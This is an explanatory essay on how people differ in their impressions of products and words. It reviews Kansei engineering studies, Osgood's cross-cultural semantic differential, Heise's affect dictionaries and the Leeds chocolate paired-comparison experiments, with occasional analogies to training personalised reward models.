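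Another method compares each person with the average. A person's ratings can be used to place a set of laptops on a map, with the adjectives as directions. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis turns the map, and flips it if necessary, to match the average map as closely as possible. *A Proposal of Clustering Method for Subjects by Individuality* (Yamamoto, Yoshikawa and Furuhashi, 2006) applied this to ratings of laptop images and grouped people by how much their maps had to change and how much mismatch remained. If a map fits well after a large turn, this suggests that the person distinguishes the laptops much as others do but uses the adjectives differently. A large remaining mismatch suggests that the person sees different similarities between the laptops. *Grouping of SD Evaluation Data Using Clustering Method Based on Distributed Structure* (Kuroda, Yoshikawa and Furuhashi, 2007) developed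 the approach to find majority and minority groups and compare how their members use impression words.

In *Segmentation in Kansei Engineering Studies Based on the Emotional Response*, Marco-Almagro, Tort-Martorell and Schütte (2018) found that opposite reactions to fruit juice cancelled out, as in the invented table. They showed 19 people photographs of 16 juices, which varied in colour (yellow or orange), container (glass or goblet), and whether they had ice, a straw or a decoration. Each person rated every juice on seven words, including "refreshing", "exotic" and "natural".

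The researchers first grouped the participants separately for each word. They measured the distance between two people as 1 minus the correlation between their ratings, which ranges from 0 when the ratings rise and fall together to 2 when they are exactly opposite. Correlation doesn't depend on how high or how spread out a person's ratings are, so this measure removes most differences in how people use the scale.

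The researchers found two groups among the 19 people who rated how "refreshing" the juice looked. Ice made it look more refreshing to both groups, but more so to one. Colour affected the two groups in opposite directions, and its effect disappeared when the researchers analysed everyone together.

In the second step, the distance between two people was the number of words for which they were in different groups. This produced five overall groups, averaging fewer than four people each.

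*Classification of Individuals based on Relationship between their Impression and Preference* (Inomata, Fujii and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study, grouped people by why they liked cars. In the study, 782 people rated line drawings of 42 cars on 29 qualities and on how much they liked each car. A car designer traced the drawings from photographs and replaced the makers' badges with invented ones. The researchers excluded anyone who gave all 42 cars the same rating on at least one quality. For each of the remaining 655 people, they calculated how strongly each quality correlated with liking, and they grouped people with similar correlations.

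They found seven groups. The correlation between "compact" and liking was −0.50 in one group, with 13% of people, and +0.49 in another, with 8%. The first group strongly preferred cars that looked high-class (0.69), while the second did not (−0.11). In a third group, with 12%, no quality had a correlation with liking above 0.14. Those people may not care how cars look, or they may have rushed through the questionnaire.

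Inomata and colleagues chose correlations because two people can like the same car for different reasons. Similarly, two chatbot raters may both pick a short, polite answer, one because it is short and the other because it is polite. A reward model that groups raters by their past choices would put them together, but they would disagree when choosing between a short, rude answer and a long, polite one.

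### When one word has several meanings

The correlations in the car study can't fully separate how much weight someone gives a quality from what they mean by the word for it. In *Extraction of Latent Emotional Factors by Analyzing Human Sensitivity Towards Unexplored Design*, Yanagisawa, Kataoka and colleagues (2009) studied meaning directly, using vacuum cleaner sounds. For each adjective scale, they grouped listeners whose ratings of the sounds correlated. They then compared each group's ratings with other scales and with physical measurements of the sound to infer what the adjective meant to that group.

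In a first test with the sounds of ten existing products, listeners understood "expensive" in at least two ways. One group thought pleasant, composed and quiet sounds were expensive. Another associated "expensive" with clear sounds and tended to find louder sounds more expensive. Making a machine quieter would therefore tend to make it seem more expensive to the first group but less expensive to the second.

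The researchers then edited recordings to create 18 sounds unlike those of existing products, and played these and some existing sounds to a new panel. (The paper gives the panel's size as 30, but the reported percentages fit 35.) They also added a scale from reliable to unreliable, and the panelists fell into two main groups of similar size in how they used it. The table shows how each group's ratings of reliability correlated with other ratings of the same sounds.

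| Share of listeners | "Composed" | "Silent" | "Powerful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.14 |
| 29% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

The first group apparently thought a machine sounded reliable when it was calm and quiet, while the second thought so when it was powerful. The largest group for "expensive" gave ratings that correlated with both versions of "reliable".

This distinction gave the designers an option besides cutting noise. Sounds seemed more reliable in the powerful sense if they were louder and less sharp and had an audible motor tone near 500 hertz. A quieter machine would therefore seem more reliable in one sense but less reliable in the other.

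Some of the results held up with new people. Yanagisawa and colleagues compared how the largest group in each panel rated the sounds that both panels had heard. The correlations on six scales ranged from 0.79 to 0.87. However, this comparison covered only the largest groups and a handful of sounds, and the smaller groups are the most likely to have arisen by chance.

Researchers can also look for differences in what people mean by words by comparing two people's whole vocabularies. Yamamoto, Yoshikawa and Furuhashi (2006), in *Visualization of Similarity Between Subjects' Meanings of Impression Words*, had people rate PowerPoint design templates and plotted two people's adjectives in the same space. If one person's "friendly" lies close to another's "childish", they used those words for similar designs.

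More concrete wording can help raters agree. Gonzalez, Cho and colleagues (2010), in *Models from Psychology and Marketing Applied to Kansei Engineering*, describe a study of "craftsmanship" in car interiors. Raters using an existing industry tool agreed very little. The researchers replaced its questions with a list of clearly defined attributes, such as stitching quality and the glovebox's ease of use, and agreement rose to an acceptable level. Developers who ask raters whether a chatbot's answer is "helpful" may face a similar problem. But concrete questions work only if they still cover what people meant by the broad word.

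People seem to agree more about words for physical properties. In *Specification of Individuality in Causal Relationships among Texture-related Attributes, Emotions, and Preferences*, Okamoto, Nagano and colleagues (2016) had 11 students touch 46 flat materials hidden behind a curtain, including wood, fake fur and aluminium foil cloth. The students judged how strongly each of 29 pairs of adjectives affected each of the others, from 0 to 5, rather than rating each material. For example, they judged how much rough–smooth affects comfortable–uncomfortable. Each student made 29 × 28 = 812 judgements, which the researchers could use to draw a diagram of influences for that student, including indirect influences that pass through other adjectives.

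The diagrams had three main layers, with physical descriptions at the bottom, emotions and attributes such as simple–complex in the middle, and preferences at the top. The researchers sorted the students into three groups, whose diagrams all had the same five pairs at the bottom: warm–cold, sticky–slippery, wet–dry, uneven–flat and rough–smooth. The middle layers differed considerably between groups.

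Okamoto, Nagano and colleagues report in *Individual differences of tactile perception, affect, and preference* that the groups also had the same pairs at the top, such as like–dislike and happy–sad, but the influences on those pairs differed between groups. In one group, happy–sad depended on how interesting and warm the materials felt. In another, it depended on how interesting, comfortable and exciting they felt.

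The result resembles the one for Chopin, where students agreed more about tempo and mood than about attractiveness. But Okamoto and colleagues asked people how they *thought* their impressions were connected, and people may be wrong about what makes them like a material. Someone who says warmth matters might like cold materials just as much in an ordinary rating study.

### Would the groups appear again?

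Cluster analysis can divide almost any collection of people into groups, including people who differ only by chance. The juice study grouped people by their ratings of refreshment and then found that the groups disagreed about which juices looked refreshing. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the method separates people with dissimilar ratings. The touch study has the same weakness, because it chose groups that were far apart and then used a statistical test to confirm that they were. A fairer test would form groups from ratings of half the juices or materials and check whether those groups also disagree about the other half.

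*Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, a review of cluster analyses of behavioural data, suggests that the problem is widespread. The median study had 322 participants, probably too few to find the right number of groups unless the groups differ greatly on many measures. A third of the studies never tested whether a single group would fit best, and every study in the review reported at least two groups. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2022) notes that researchers planning a study also have no firmly established way to calculate how likely it is to detect real groups, and uses simulations to estimate this likelihood.

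By this standard, the samples of 11 and 19 people are tiny, but both studies still demonstrate how a method works. Nineteen people are enough to show that averages can hide opposite reactions, but too few to estimate how many kinds of juice drinker there are. The car study's 655 people make its results more credible, though its researchers chose seven groups partly because they found an eighth hard to interpret.

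*AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data* divided coffee drinkers into two groups, one that preferred roasted and dark chocolate flavours and one that preferred fruity and floral ones. An earlier analysis with another clustering method had found two similar groups, but the overlap in membership was only about 25% for the "roasted" groups and 34% for the "fruity" ones. This might not matter to a coffee company, since both analyses suggest selling two kinds of coffee. It would be a serious problem for a personalised reward model, which has to predict what a particular person will like.

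Researchers can check whether groups are stable by repeating the analysis on part of the data. *Segmentation of Young Polish Consumers in Relation to Product Attributes* sorted 947 respondents into four groups by their willingness to eat food containing insects, then repeated the analysis 100 times with 80% of the data. Agreement averaged 0.92 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance, but the middle 95% of the runs ranged from 0.56 to 1. High agreement shows that the groups don't depend on a few respondents, but not that the boundaries between them are real, since an algorithm can also divide a continuum in the same place every time.

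Gonzalez and colleagues describe some models of choice that give each consumer different values, and others that sort consumers into a few classes and give everyone in a class the same values. Individual values would suit the Chopin students better, because so many of them were near the middle. But they require more data about each person, whereas a model with classes can also use data from similar people.

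### Trees instead of dimensions

Most of these methods assume that people's impressions fit in a space where similar products lie close together and the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that judgements about meaning are often asymmetric. For example, people may find a son more like his father than the father like his son.

They point to an alternative from the psychologist Amos Tversky, which treats each product as a set of features. Shared features make two products more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less so:

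similarity of A to B = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only A has) − β × (features only B has)

Suppose a copy of a watch shares three features with the original. The copy also has one feature of its own, and the original has four. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of the copy to the original is 3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, while the similarity of the original to the copy is 3 − 2 − 0.1 = 0.9. Distances between points on a map can't represent both numbers, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

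Gonzalez and colleagues propose representing such features with an additive tree. Products sit at the tips of the branches, and the length of the path between two tips shows how different they are. This suits products that fall into categories. All electric cars could share a branch, for instance, whereas a map would have to place them along a scale of how electric they are. But the path between two tips is equally long in both directions, so an ordinary additive tree can't represent the asymmetry between the father and son either, which supports Tversky's feature sets more than trees.

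It is also unclear whether trees would describe Kansei ratings better than dimensions do, because Gonzalez and colleagues did not fit a tree to such ratings. Dimensions worked reasonably well for the descriptive scales in the Chopin study, where tempo varies by degree. Trees may do better for products that people recognise by type. A researcher could fit both to the same people's judgements and test which better predicts their judgements of products left out of the analysis.

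## The semantic differential across languages and cultures

Two people who speak the same language can mean different things by "reliable". The problem is worse between languages, because a translator may choose a word that is stronger or more flattering than the original. If Germans rate a kettle as more reliable than Koreans do, the difference may come from the translation.

Osgood ran into this problem after he, Suci and Tannenbaum published *The Measurement of Meaning* in 1957. Their American raters' answers had fallen into three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (lively or still). Tests in other languages gave similar results, but they used scales translated from English. According to the sociologist David Heise's *Surveying Cultures* (2010), reviewers objected that the translated scales might simply have kept the peculiarities of English. The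 linguist Uriel Weinreich also argued that the scales captured words' emotional associations rather than their meanings. Osgood largely accepted Weinreich's point and began to write of "affective meaning", but answering the objection about translation took another 13 years.

### Finding adjectives without translating them

The main analysis in *Cross-Cultural Universals of Affective Meaning* (Osgood, May and Miron, 1975) covered 21 communities, including speakers of Finnish, Greek, Thai and Turkish and three language groups in India. The only material the researchers translated from English was a list of 100 familiar nouns, such as "mother", "danger" and "thunder".

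In each community, 100 teenage boys supplied an adjective for every noun by completing phrases such as "The thunder is ___", adapted to the local grammar. This produced 10,000 answers, many of them the same. A computer program then picked out about 60 adjectives that the boys used often, with many different nouns, and in a different pattern from the other adjectives. Ten fluent speakers named the opposites, which left 50 usable pairs. Local staff added ten pairs they thought important, and a first round of analysis cut the total back to 50. Another 200 boys then rated the nouns, using each pair as a seven-point scale.

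The researchers chose boys aged 14 to 18 at city schools because they spoke their language fluently but had less contact with other cultures than university students. They left out girls because girls' schooling varied more from country to country. These choices made the samples easier to compare, but the results can't show how women, older people or villagers would rate the same nouns.

### Lining up 1,050 scales

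The researchers now had 50 scales in each of 21 communities. They had no translations to connect the scales, so they used the nouns. In this invented example, the first scale is in English and the other two are in languages that the researcher can't read.

| Noun | good–bad | Scale X | Scale Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| friend | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| peace | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| battle | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| poison | −2 | −2 | −1 |

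Scale X correlates at 0.95 with good–bad, so it probably also measures evaluation. Scale Y is uncorrelated with good–bad. Friends and battles fall at one end of it and peace and poison at the other, so it may have to do with activity.

Osgood, May and Miron factor-analysed all 1,050 scales together, using the average rating of each noun on each scale. The first factor was evaluation, the second potency and the third activity, and scales from every community contributed to all three. Potency was the least widely shared, because some communities' scales were only weakly related to it.

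The analysis treats each noun as meaning the same thing everywhere, which the researchers admitted was untrue. But if "thunder" means something different in Thai, its Thai ratings will fit less well with those from elsewhere. Such differences make shared dimensions harder to find, so they can't easily explain the shared dimensions the researchers found.

### Did the method favour evaluation?

The procedure did favor evaluative adjectives, because it selected words that people use with many different nouns. Almost anything can be good or bad, but few things can be salty. Many of the 100 nouns, such as "crime", "love", "poison" and "peace", also have strong moral or emotional associations, which gave people more reason to use the ends of a good–bad scale than a list of garden tools would have. The researchers expected evaluative pairs to predominate, so they had local staff add ten more pairs.

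This is a good explanation for the size of the evaluation dimension, but it doesn't explain why potency and activity came next. It also doesn't explain why boys in 21 communities largely agreed on which nouns were good, because the procedure selected adjectives, not ratings. Research using other methods gives the three dimensions some support. In 1897, the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed three similar dimensions of feeling from introspection alone: pleasant or unpleasant, arousing or subduing, and strained or relaxed. Later researchers found comparable dimensions in facial expressions and body language.

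The three dimensions summarise differences between very unlike things, such as battles and bread. Twenty kettles differ much less, so a designer comparing them needs dimensions that separate one kettle from another, as soothing–agitating did for Chopin's preludes. If a developer had people rate chatbot answers on dozens of adjectives, the largest dimension would probably be good–bad again. That wouldn't show that people care more about general quality than about tone, because a dimension's size depends partly on which adjectives and answers the study includes.

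### Agreement about mothers, disagreement about wine

If two cultures both judge things as good or bad, they can still disagree about which things are good. To compare cultures in this respect, Osgood's team collected ratings of 620 concepts, from colours and foods to kinship and religion. In each community, 40 teenage boys rated each concept on 12 local scales, four for each dimension. This part of the project eventually grew to 30 communities, according to Heise (2014), in *Cultural variations in sentiments*. (Heise's earlier book gives 31.)

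Osgood fell ill before the team could publish the full ratings, the project broke up, and the data disappeared. But in 1978 Heise had gone to the University of Illinois bookstore and bought a computer printout of the results for 17 communities, which he later digitised.

Each concept has three average ratings, E, P and A, which run from −3 to +3. Heise measured how far apart two communities placed a concept with the ordinary formula for distance:

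distance = √[(E₁ − E₂)² + (P₁ − P₂)² + (A₁ − A₂)²]

The largest distance was 5.0, between Germany and Malaysia, for "wine". German boys rated it very good, with an evaluation of 2.3. Malaysia is mostly Muslim and Islam forbids alcohol, which probably accounts for most of the gap. The boys in both countries could use a good–bad scale, but they disagreed about how good wine is.

Wine was unusual. For a typical concept, the median distance between two communities was 1.1 or 1.2, a little more than the step from "slightly good" to "quite good". Boys in all 17 communities saw mothers and children as good, and saw mothers as more powerful than children. Across the whole list of concepts, evaluations correlated between 0.51 and 0.90 for every pair of communities but one. Agreement about activity was much less consistent, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.80.

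Nationality, region and religion were poor guides to which communities agreed. One of the 17 communities consisted of Black teenagers in segregated parts of Chicago. The researchers treated African-American Vernacular English as a separate language and collected its adjectives from scratch, as they had done abroad. Across all the concepts, the distance between Black and white Americans was 33.6, slightly more than the 32.8 between white Americans and Germans. A company that averaged the two American groups into one rating would have hidden this difference.

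### Dictionaries of feelings

Heise used such ratings to build affect control theory, which holds that people try to act in ways that confirm the feelings their culture attaches to social roles. If people see doctors as good and powerful, they expect doctors to do good and powerful things. To make predictions with the theory, researchers need to know how people in a culture feel about hundreds of roles and actions, so they compile dictionaries that give three numbers for each word instead of a definition.

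By 2009 the researchers had dictionaries for the United States, Canada, Ireland, Germany, Japan and China. The first large one, from North Carolina in 1975, covered 650 social identities and 600 behaviours. Their website, Affect Control Theory, also lists an American student dictionary from 2015.

Heise compares American ratings from the 1970s with Japanese ones from the 1990s:

| Concept | Country | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
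|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother | United States | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| mother | Japan | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| baby | United States | 1.6 | −2.2 | 2.5 |
| baby | Japan | 0.2 | −2.6 | 2.5 |

From these numbers, the theory's software predicts that American mothers will admire, amuse and cuddle their babies, while Japanese mothers will tend more towards teaching, protecting and soothing theirs. These predictions are based on students' ratings of words, not on observations of mothers.

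A dictionary with one entry per word makes sense only if people in a culture mostly agree on how the words feel. Heise tested for this agreement with 1,113 American students, each of whom rated 100 of 1,500 concepts. For evaluation, the largest shared pattern was typically 22 times as large as the next, compared with about five times for potency and activity. Ambrasat and colleagues (2014) also found wide agreement within one society, with small but systematic differences by social status. Feelings can also change over time. The theory's reading list includes work from 2023 on how the meanings of occupations changed in the United States during the Covid-19 pandemic.

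The researchers who run these surveys want to know what a culture shares, so they treat stable differences between individuals as error. A personalised reward model is meant to capture those differences. Shared judgments and individual differences can coexist, since people may agree that doctors are better than robbers and still disagree about which of two polite chatbot answers is better. Raters' agreement on a broad range of concepts therefore isn't evidence that they will agree about items that are similar to each other.

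### When the same number means different things

The American and Japanese students' ratings of "mother" differ by 2.1 points on activity, and part of this gap may come from how the scales were labelled. In North Carolina, the inactive end was labelled "slow, dead, quiet, stiff, old". In Japan it was *osoi, ochitsuita, shizuka na*, which Heise translates as "slow, old, quiet", although *ochitsuita* usually means calm or composed. A student might call a mother composed as a compliment, but few would want to call her dead or stiff.

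Measurement invariance is the condition that a scale means the same thing in each group. Statisticians usually describe it with a simple model of how someone's impression becomes a rating:

rating = τ + λ × impression + error

Here τ is the rating people give when their impression is neutral, and λ is how many points the rating rises when the impression rises by one unit. Researchers test for invariance in steps, adding a requirement at each step.

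| Level | What must match between groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which scales belong to which dimension | the general structure |
| Metric | λ for each scale | how impressions relate to other things, such as price |
| Scalar | τ for each scale | average impressions |
| Strict | the amount of error in each scale | how much the raw ratings vary |

Suppose people in countries A and B have the same impressions of two kettles. They find one elegant (+2) and the other inelegant (−2). In country A, τ is 4 and λ is 1, so people there rate the kettles 6 and 2 on a seven-point scale. The table shows two ways in which country B's ratings could differ.

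| Kettle | Country A | Country B, if its word for "elegant" is more demanding (τ = 3) | Country B, if people avoid the ends of the scale (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Inelegant | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If a researcher shows people only the elegant kettle, country B's average is 5 under either explanation, and the researcher may conclude that people there find the kettle less elegant. The second kettle helps to tell the two explanations apart, because the demanding word lowers both ratings, while avoiding the ends of the scale pulls both towards the middle.

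Avoiding the ends of a scale is a response style, a habit of using scales in a certain way whatever the item. Heise describes raters who exaggerate their answers and others who mute them. Taylor, Dagot and Gardner, in *The Use of the Semantic Differential in Cross Cultural Research*, trace the search for national response styles on these scales back to a 1957 comparison of how Japanese and Americans rated inkblots. A response style is harder to detect than a bad translation. A mistranslated word will make its scale behave differently from the others, which a test of invariance can reveal. But when people in one country give higher marks on every scale, the researcher may mistake the habit for a real difference in impressions.

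Researchers can correct for response style by subtracting each person's average from their ratings and dividing by the spread. But if people in one country really like all the kettles more, the correction will remove that difference too.

These problems do little to weaken the finding that the three dimensions recur. Osgood, May and Miron relied on correlations, so they would have got the same dimensions if every Thai average had been a point higher or half as far from the middle. The problems matter more for the distances between cultures, because Heise calculated them by subtracting one community's ratings from another's, and each community had its own adjectives. Muted answers could explain some of the typical distance of 1.1 or 1.2, though they are unlikely to explain a distance of 5.0 for wine.

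A scale can also measure different things for different people within a country. Among Heise's American students, one group rated a gunman as very powerful (3.61) and another as quite powerless (−2.39). The second group tended to rate anything good as powerful and anything bad as weak, so they were using the potency scale much like a second evaluation scale and probably didn't think gunmen were harmless. Evaluation and potency ratings correlated at 0.88 in the third of students who did this most, compared with 0.28 in the third who did it least. If this habit were more common in one country than another, the countries' average ratings of gunmen would differ even if everyone felt the same way about gunmen.

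### Bilinguals and pictures

One way to separate language from culture is to test the same people in two languages. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1956 study in which bilinguals used the semantic space in much the same way in both languages. But those bilinguals had learned each language within its own culture, so Taylor and colleagues recommended also testing people who use two languages within one culture, as many Filipinos do.

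Another way is to use drawings instead of words. Osgood's team had people in the United States, Finland, Germany, India and Japan rate 50 concepts on 64 scales with contrasting drawings at the ends, such as a curvy line and a jagged one. Symmetrical and asymmetrical shapes worked as an evaluation scale in all five countries. The drawings for potency and activity worked reasonably well in Finland, Germany and Japan but not in the United States or India.

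People also sometimes took the drawings literally. They matched chairs with angular shapes and clouds with rounded ones, presumably because those are their actual shapes. Words can cause the same problem. English speakers usually use sweet–sour to express approval or disapproval, but they rate a lemon as sour because it tastes sour. Heise gives lemons a rating of −2 on this scale and +1 on good–bad and kind–cruel, so the average of the three is zero, which wrongly suggests that people have no feelings about lemons. This is a particular risk in product research, where an adjective such as "warm" may describe a lamp metaphorically and a blanket literally.

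### The same products in Japan and Thailand

Cross-cultural Kansei studies have an advantage over the studies of nouns because people in each country can look at the same object. In *Anthropomorphism and the Kansei Evaluation in Product Design Between Japan and Thailand*, Tanaka and colleagues ran separate experiments in which 60 people in Japan and 70 in Thailand used adjective scales to rate 16 images of products with human-like features. They expected differences because, although the two countries share some cultural foundations, their design styles are distinct. Thai temples, for example, are vivid and ornate.

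They found that preferences for human-like products were divided in Japan and more ambiguous in Thailand. An average could hide this difference, as with the floral milk carton, because strong likes and dislikes in Japan could cancel out to the same average as lukewarm ratings in Thailand. A manufacturer might do well to sell two versions in Japan, one with a face and one without. In Thailand, it would first have to find out whether people are indifferent to the face or have mixed feelings about it.

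Response style could also contribute to the result, because people who tend to mark the middle of a scale will look ambivalent about anything. Researchers could check this by adding a few products that almost everyone in both countries finds beautiful or ugly. If Thai raters used the ends of the scale for those products and stayed near the middle for the human-like ones, their middle ratings would more likely reflect ambivalence about the designs. The same check would be useful when people in several countries rate AI answers.

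## Rating compared with choosing: the Leeds confectionery experiments

Some people habitually avoid the ends of a rating scale, which makes their ratings harder to compare with other people's. Asking people to choose between two products avoids this problem. But designers also need to know whether choices and ratings lead to the same conclusions about the products, and engineers at the University of Leeds tested this with chocolates.

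### Four chocolates, rated and compared

In the first experiment, which Camargo and Henson published in 2011, 306 people judged four chocolates: a Ferrero Rocher, a Lindor, and a Caramel and a Milky Way from a box of Mars Celebrations. They marked on a five-point scale how much they agreed with 24 statements about how special each chocolate was. Such agreement scales, called Likert scales, don't use pairs of opposite adjectives, so the experiment didn't test the semantic differential itself. Twelve of the statements could be combined into a measure of a single quality, "specialness".

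In *Measuring Affective Responses to Confectionaries Using Paired Comparisons*, Ahmad, Holt and Henson (2018) ran the second experiment with 157 other people. Each time, a computer showed them two of the chocolates and one of the twelve statements, some slightly reworded, and they picked the chocolate that fitted the statement better. Four chocolates make six pairs, so each person made 6 × 12 = 72 choices. The real chocolates lay beside the screen, and people could touch them but not eat them.

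The table shows where each experiment placed the chocolates on a scale of specialness, with standard errors in brackets.

| Chocolate | Position from ratings | Position from choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrero Rocher | 1.08 (0.10) | 1.41 (0.26) |
| Lindor | 0.78 (0.10) | 0.55 (0.19) |
| Caramel | −0.50 (0.10) | −0.72 (0.23) |
| Milky Way | −1.37 (0.10) | −1.24 (0.23) |

The positions are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Both sets of positions average roughly zero by convention, so only the distances between chocolates can be compared.

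The ratings and the choices give the same order, and the distances are similar given the errors. The gap between the Ferrero Rocher and the Lindor differs most, at 0.30 from the ratings and 0.86 from the choices. This could be chance, or it could be because someone who thinks both are very special can give both top marks but has to pick one when comparing them.

However, four products are a weak test. Two unrelated methods would rank four products the same way by chance one time in 24. These four also differ so clearly in brand and price that almost any method would probably have separated the top two from the bottom two.

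### From agreeing to choosing

Both Leeds experiments used the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests. It gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly or, in product research, agrees with a statement:

P(agree) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(β − δ))]

Here β is the person's ability, or willingness to agree, and δ is the question's difficulty, or how hard the statement is to agree with. Most statisticians adjust a model until it fits the data. Users of the Rasch model instead check whether the data fit the model, and they often drop statements or people that don't. If the data fit, researchers can place people and statements on one scale with equal units, and they can reuse that scale. Camargo and Henson (2015) had people rate new prototypes with a recalibrated scale, and the responses fell within the range that the original scale predicted.

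Ahmad and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to one form of the Rasch model. To see why, suppose that a person separately decides whether to call chocolate A special and whether to call chocolate B special. Now look only at the cases in which they agree about one chocolate but not the other. The probability that they chose A is

exp(β − δ<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(β − δ<sub>A</sub>) + exp(β − δ<sub>B</sub>)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(δ<sub>B</sub> − δ<sub>A</sub>))]

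This is the Bradley–Terry formula with −δ as the score, and β has cancelled out. The table gives an example with δ<sub>A</sub> = 0 and δ<sub>B</sub> = 1.

| Person | Calls A special | Calls B special | Only A | Only B | Share of these cases for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 73% | 50% | 37% | 13% | 73% |
| β = 3 | 95% | 88% | 11% | 4% | 73% |

The second person calls chocolates "special" much more readily than the first, but chooses A over B exactly as often. Choices are therefore unaffected by one kind of response style. For the same reason, we can't tell from them that the second person thinks more highly of both chocolates.

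An educational test involves people and questions, but a product study involves people, statements and products. Someone may find it easy to agree that a Ferrero Rocher is stylish and hard to agree that a Milky Way is, so the statement "This chocolate is stylish" has no single difficulty. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model has no place for this third element. They turned to a many-facet version of the Rasch model, which adds a term for it. For a yes-or-no answer, it can be written

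ln[P(agree) / P(disagree)] = β<sub>person</sub> + γ<sub>product</sub> − δ<sub>statement</sub>

where γ is the specialness of the chocolate. This works well for ratings. But if we subtract the expression for chocolate B from the one for chocolate A, β and δ both cancel and leave γ<sub>A</sub> − γ<sub>B</sub>. The model then predicts the same odds for every person and every statement. To represent someone who thinks the Milky Way is the most special of the four, γ itself has to depend on the person, just as the score does in a personalised reward model.

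### Why the choices fitted so badly

The ratings had fitted the Rasch model well, but the choices fitted it extremely poorly in the analysis that gave the positions above. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the comparisons were too easy and the participants too consistent. The Rasch model assumes some inconsistency, but someone who thinks the Ferrero Rocher is more special than the Milky Way may well pick it for all twelve statements.

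*Measuring affective responses to vehicle interior textures using Paired Comparisons* (Ahmad, 2018), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, gives the share of choices that each chocolate won. It also gives scores from a second program: 1.40 for the Ferrero Rocher, 0.61 for the Lindor, −0.66 for the Caramel and −1.35 for the Milky Way. The predictions in the last column come from putting those scores into the Bradley–Terry formula.

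| Comparison | Actual share for the first | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrero Rocher or Lindor | 70% | 69% |
| Ferrero Rocher or Caramel | 91% | 89% |
| Ferrero Rocher or Milky Way | 91% | 94% |
| Lindor or Caramel | 81% | 78% |
| Lindor or Milky Way | 86% | 88% |
| Caramel or Milky Way | 72% | 67% |

No prediction is off by more than about five percentage points, so a company could safely use these scores to guess which chocolate would win. But the errors have a pattern. People picked the Caramel over the Milky Way 72% of the time, yet the Ferrero Rocher beat both equally often. A single set of scores can't reproduce this, because the less special Milky Way should lose to the Ferrero Rocher more often than the Caramel does. A minority who disliked the Ferrero Rocher, or who sometimes clicked at random, could have kept its share from rising above 91%.

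The way the researchers entered the data probably also contributed to the poor fit. To get a position for each chocolate, they recorded every choice twice, as a win for one chocolate and a loss for the other. Anyone who answered every question therefore had 72 wins and 72 losses, whatever their taste. The software also required a comparison of each chocolate with itself on each statement, so the researchers filled those 48 places with random ones and zeros.

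In the Rasch model, a person's position depends only on their total score, so the random entries were almost the only thing that could distinguish participants. Someone who picked the Milky Way every time would have had nearly the same position as someone who never picked it, so this analysis can't measure heterogeneity. Ahmad and colleagues nevertheless took the narrow spread of positions as a sign that participants' assessments varied little.

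A separate analysis in the thesis gives more detail on how participants differed. It treats each combination of a pair and a statement as a test question, whose "right" answer appears to be the chocolate that most people thought more special. Three participants gave that answer every time. Another gave it in only 14 of 71 choices, far fewer than random clicking would produce, so they either had unusual tastes or misunderstood the task. Ahmad removed participants with very unexpected answers when recalibrating the data. This suits a researcher who wants one scale for everyone, but a developer who wants to model differences in taste should first find out why those participants disagreed.

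The same analysis suggests that participants agreed most about which chocolate was more stylish and least about which they would keep for themselves. The students who rated Chopin's preludes also agreed more about what the music was like than about how much they liked it.

### Was choosing easier?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that people found choosing much easier than rating, but they inferred this from the pattern of choices, and their paper doesn't report asking participants about it. In the analysis by pairs, the most difficult comparison was between the Lindor and the Ferrero Rocher (0.89), and the easiest were between the Ferrero Rocher and the two cheaper chocolates (both −0.96). Most participants' positions were well above those of most pairs. The researchers first describe this as speculative evidence of ease and later treat it as a finding. However, the positions reflect how often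 people agreed about which chocolate was more special, and people can agree on a choice that they found difficult.

Time is a more direct measure. Participants made the 72 choices in about four to six minutes, or roughly four to five seconds each. Ahmad contrasts this with about 12.6 seconds per rating on an agreement scale, but those ratings were of textures for car interiors. Rating the same textures on adjective scales took 12.4 seconds. Choosing was probably faster, but a fair comparison would time people doing both tasks with the same products.

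Questions that people answer quickly can still annoy them. Some participants suspected that the program was repeating questions to check their consistency, because each screen looked so much like the last.

### Car textures and instrument panels

Ahmad's thesis repeated the comparison with seven textures for car interiors. 169 people compared the textures on nine statements about perceived quality. Seven textures make 21 pairs, so comparing every pair on every statement required 189 choices. The data again fitted the Rasch model very poorly, and the textures' positions from choices were only weakly related to their positions from ratings. But two separate rating studies of the textures agreed strongly with each other.

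We can't tell which format came closer to people's impressions. Consistent ratings can share a bias, and both the ratings on agreement scales and the choices correlated only weakly with the textures' measured roughness and glossiness. The result shows, however, that the agreement in the chocolate experiments may not extend to products without familiar brands and prices.

Researchers in Seoul tried a format between rating and choosing. Park (2019), in *In-depth Analysis of Affective Engineering Process*, had 24 people judge six instrument panels of the same shape, each wrapped in a different leather, on 20 adjective scales. Everyone used three formats:

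| Format | What people did | Scales that distinguished the panels |
|---|---|---|
| Panel by panel | rated one panel on every scale, then moved to the next | 13 of 20 |
| Scale by scale | rated every panel on one scale, then moved to the next | 12 of 20 |
| Relative | scored how much one panel differed from another, for all 15 pairs | 18 of 20 |

In the relative format, one panel in each pair served as the reference, so the reference changed from pair to pair. Unlike a simple choice, the answer records the size of the difference between the two panels.

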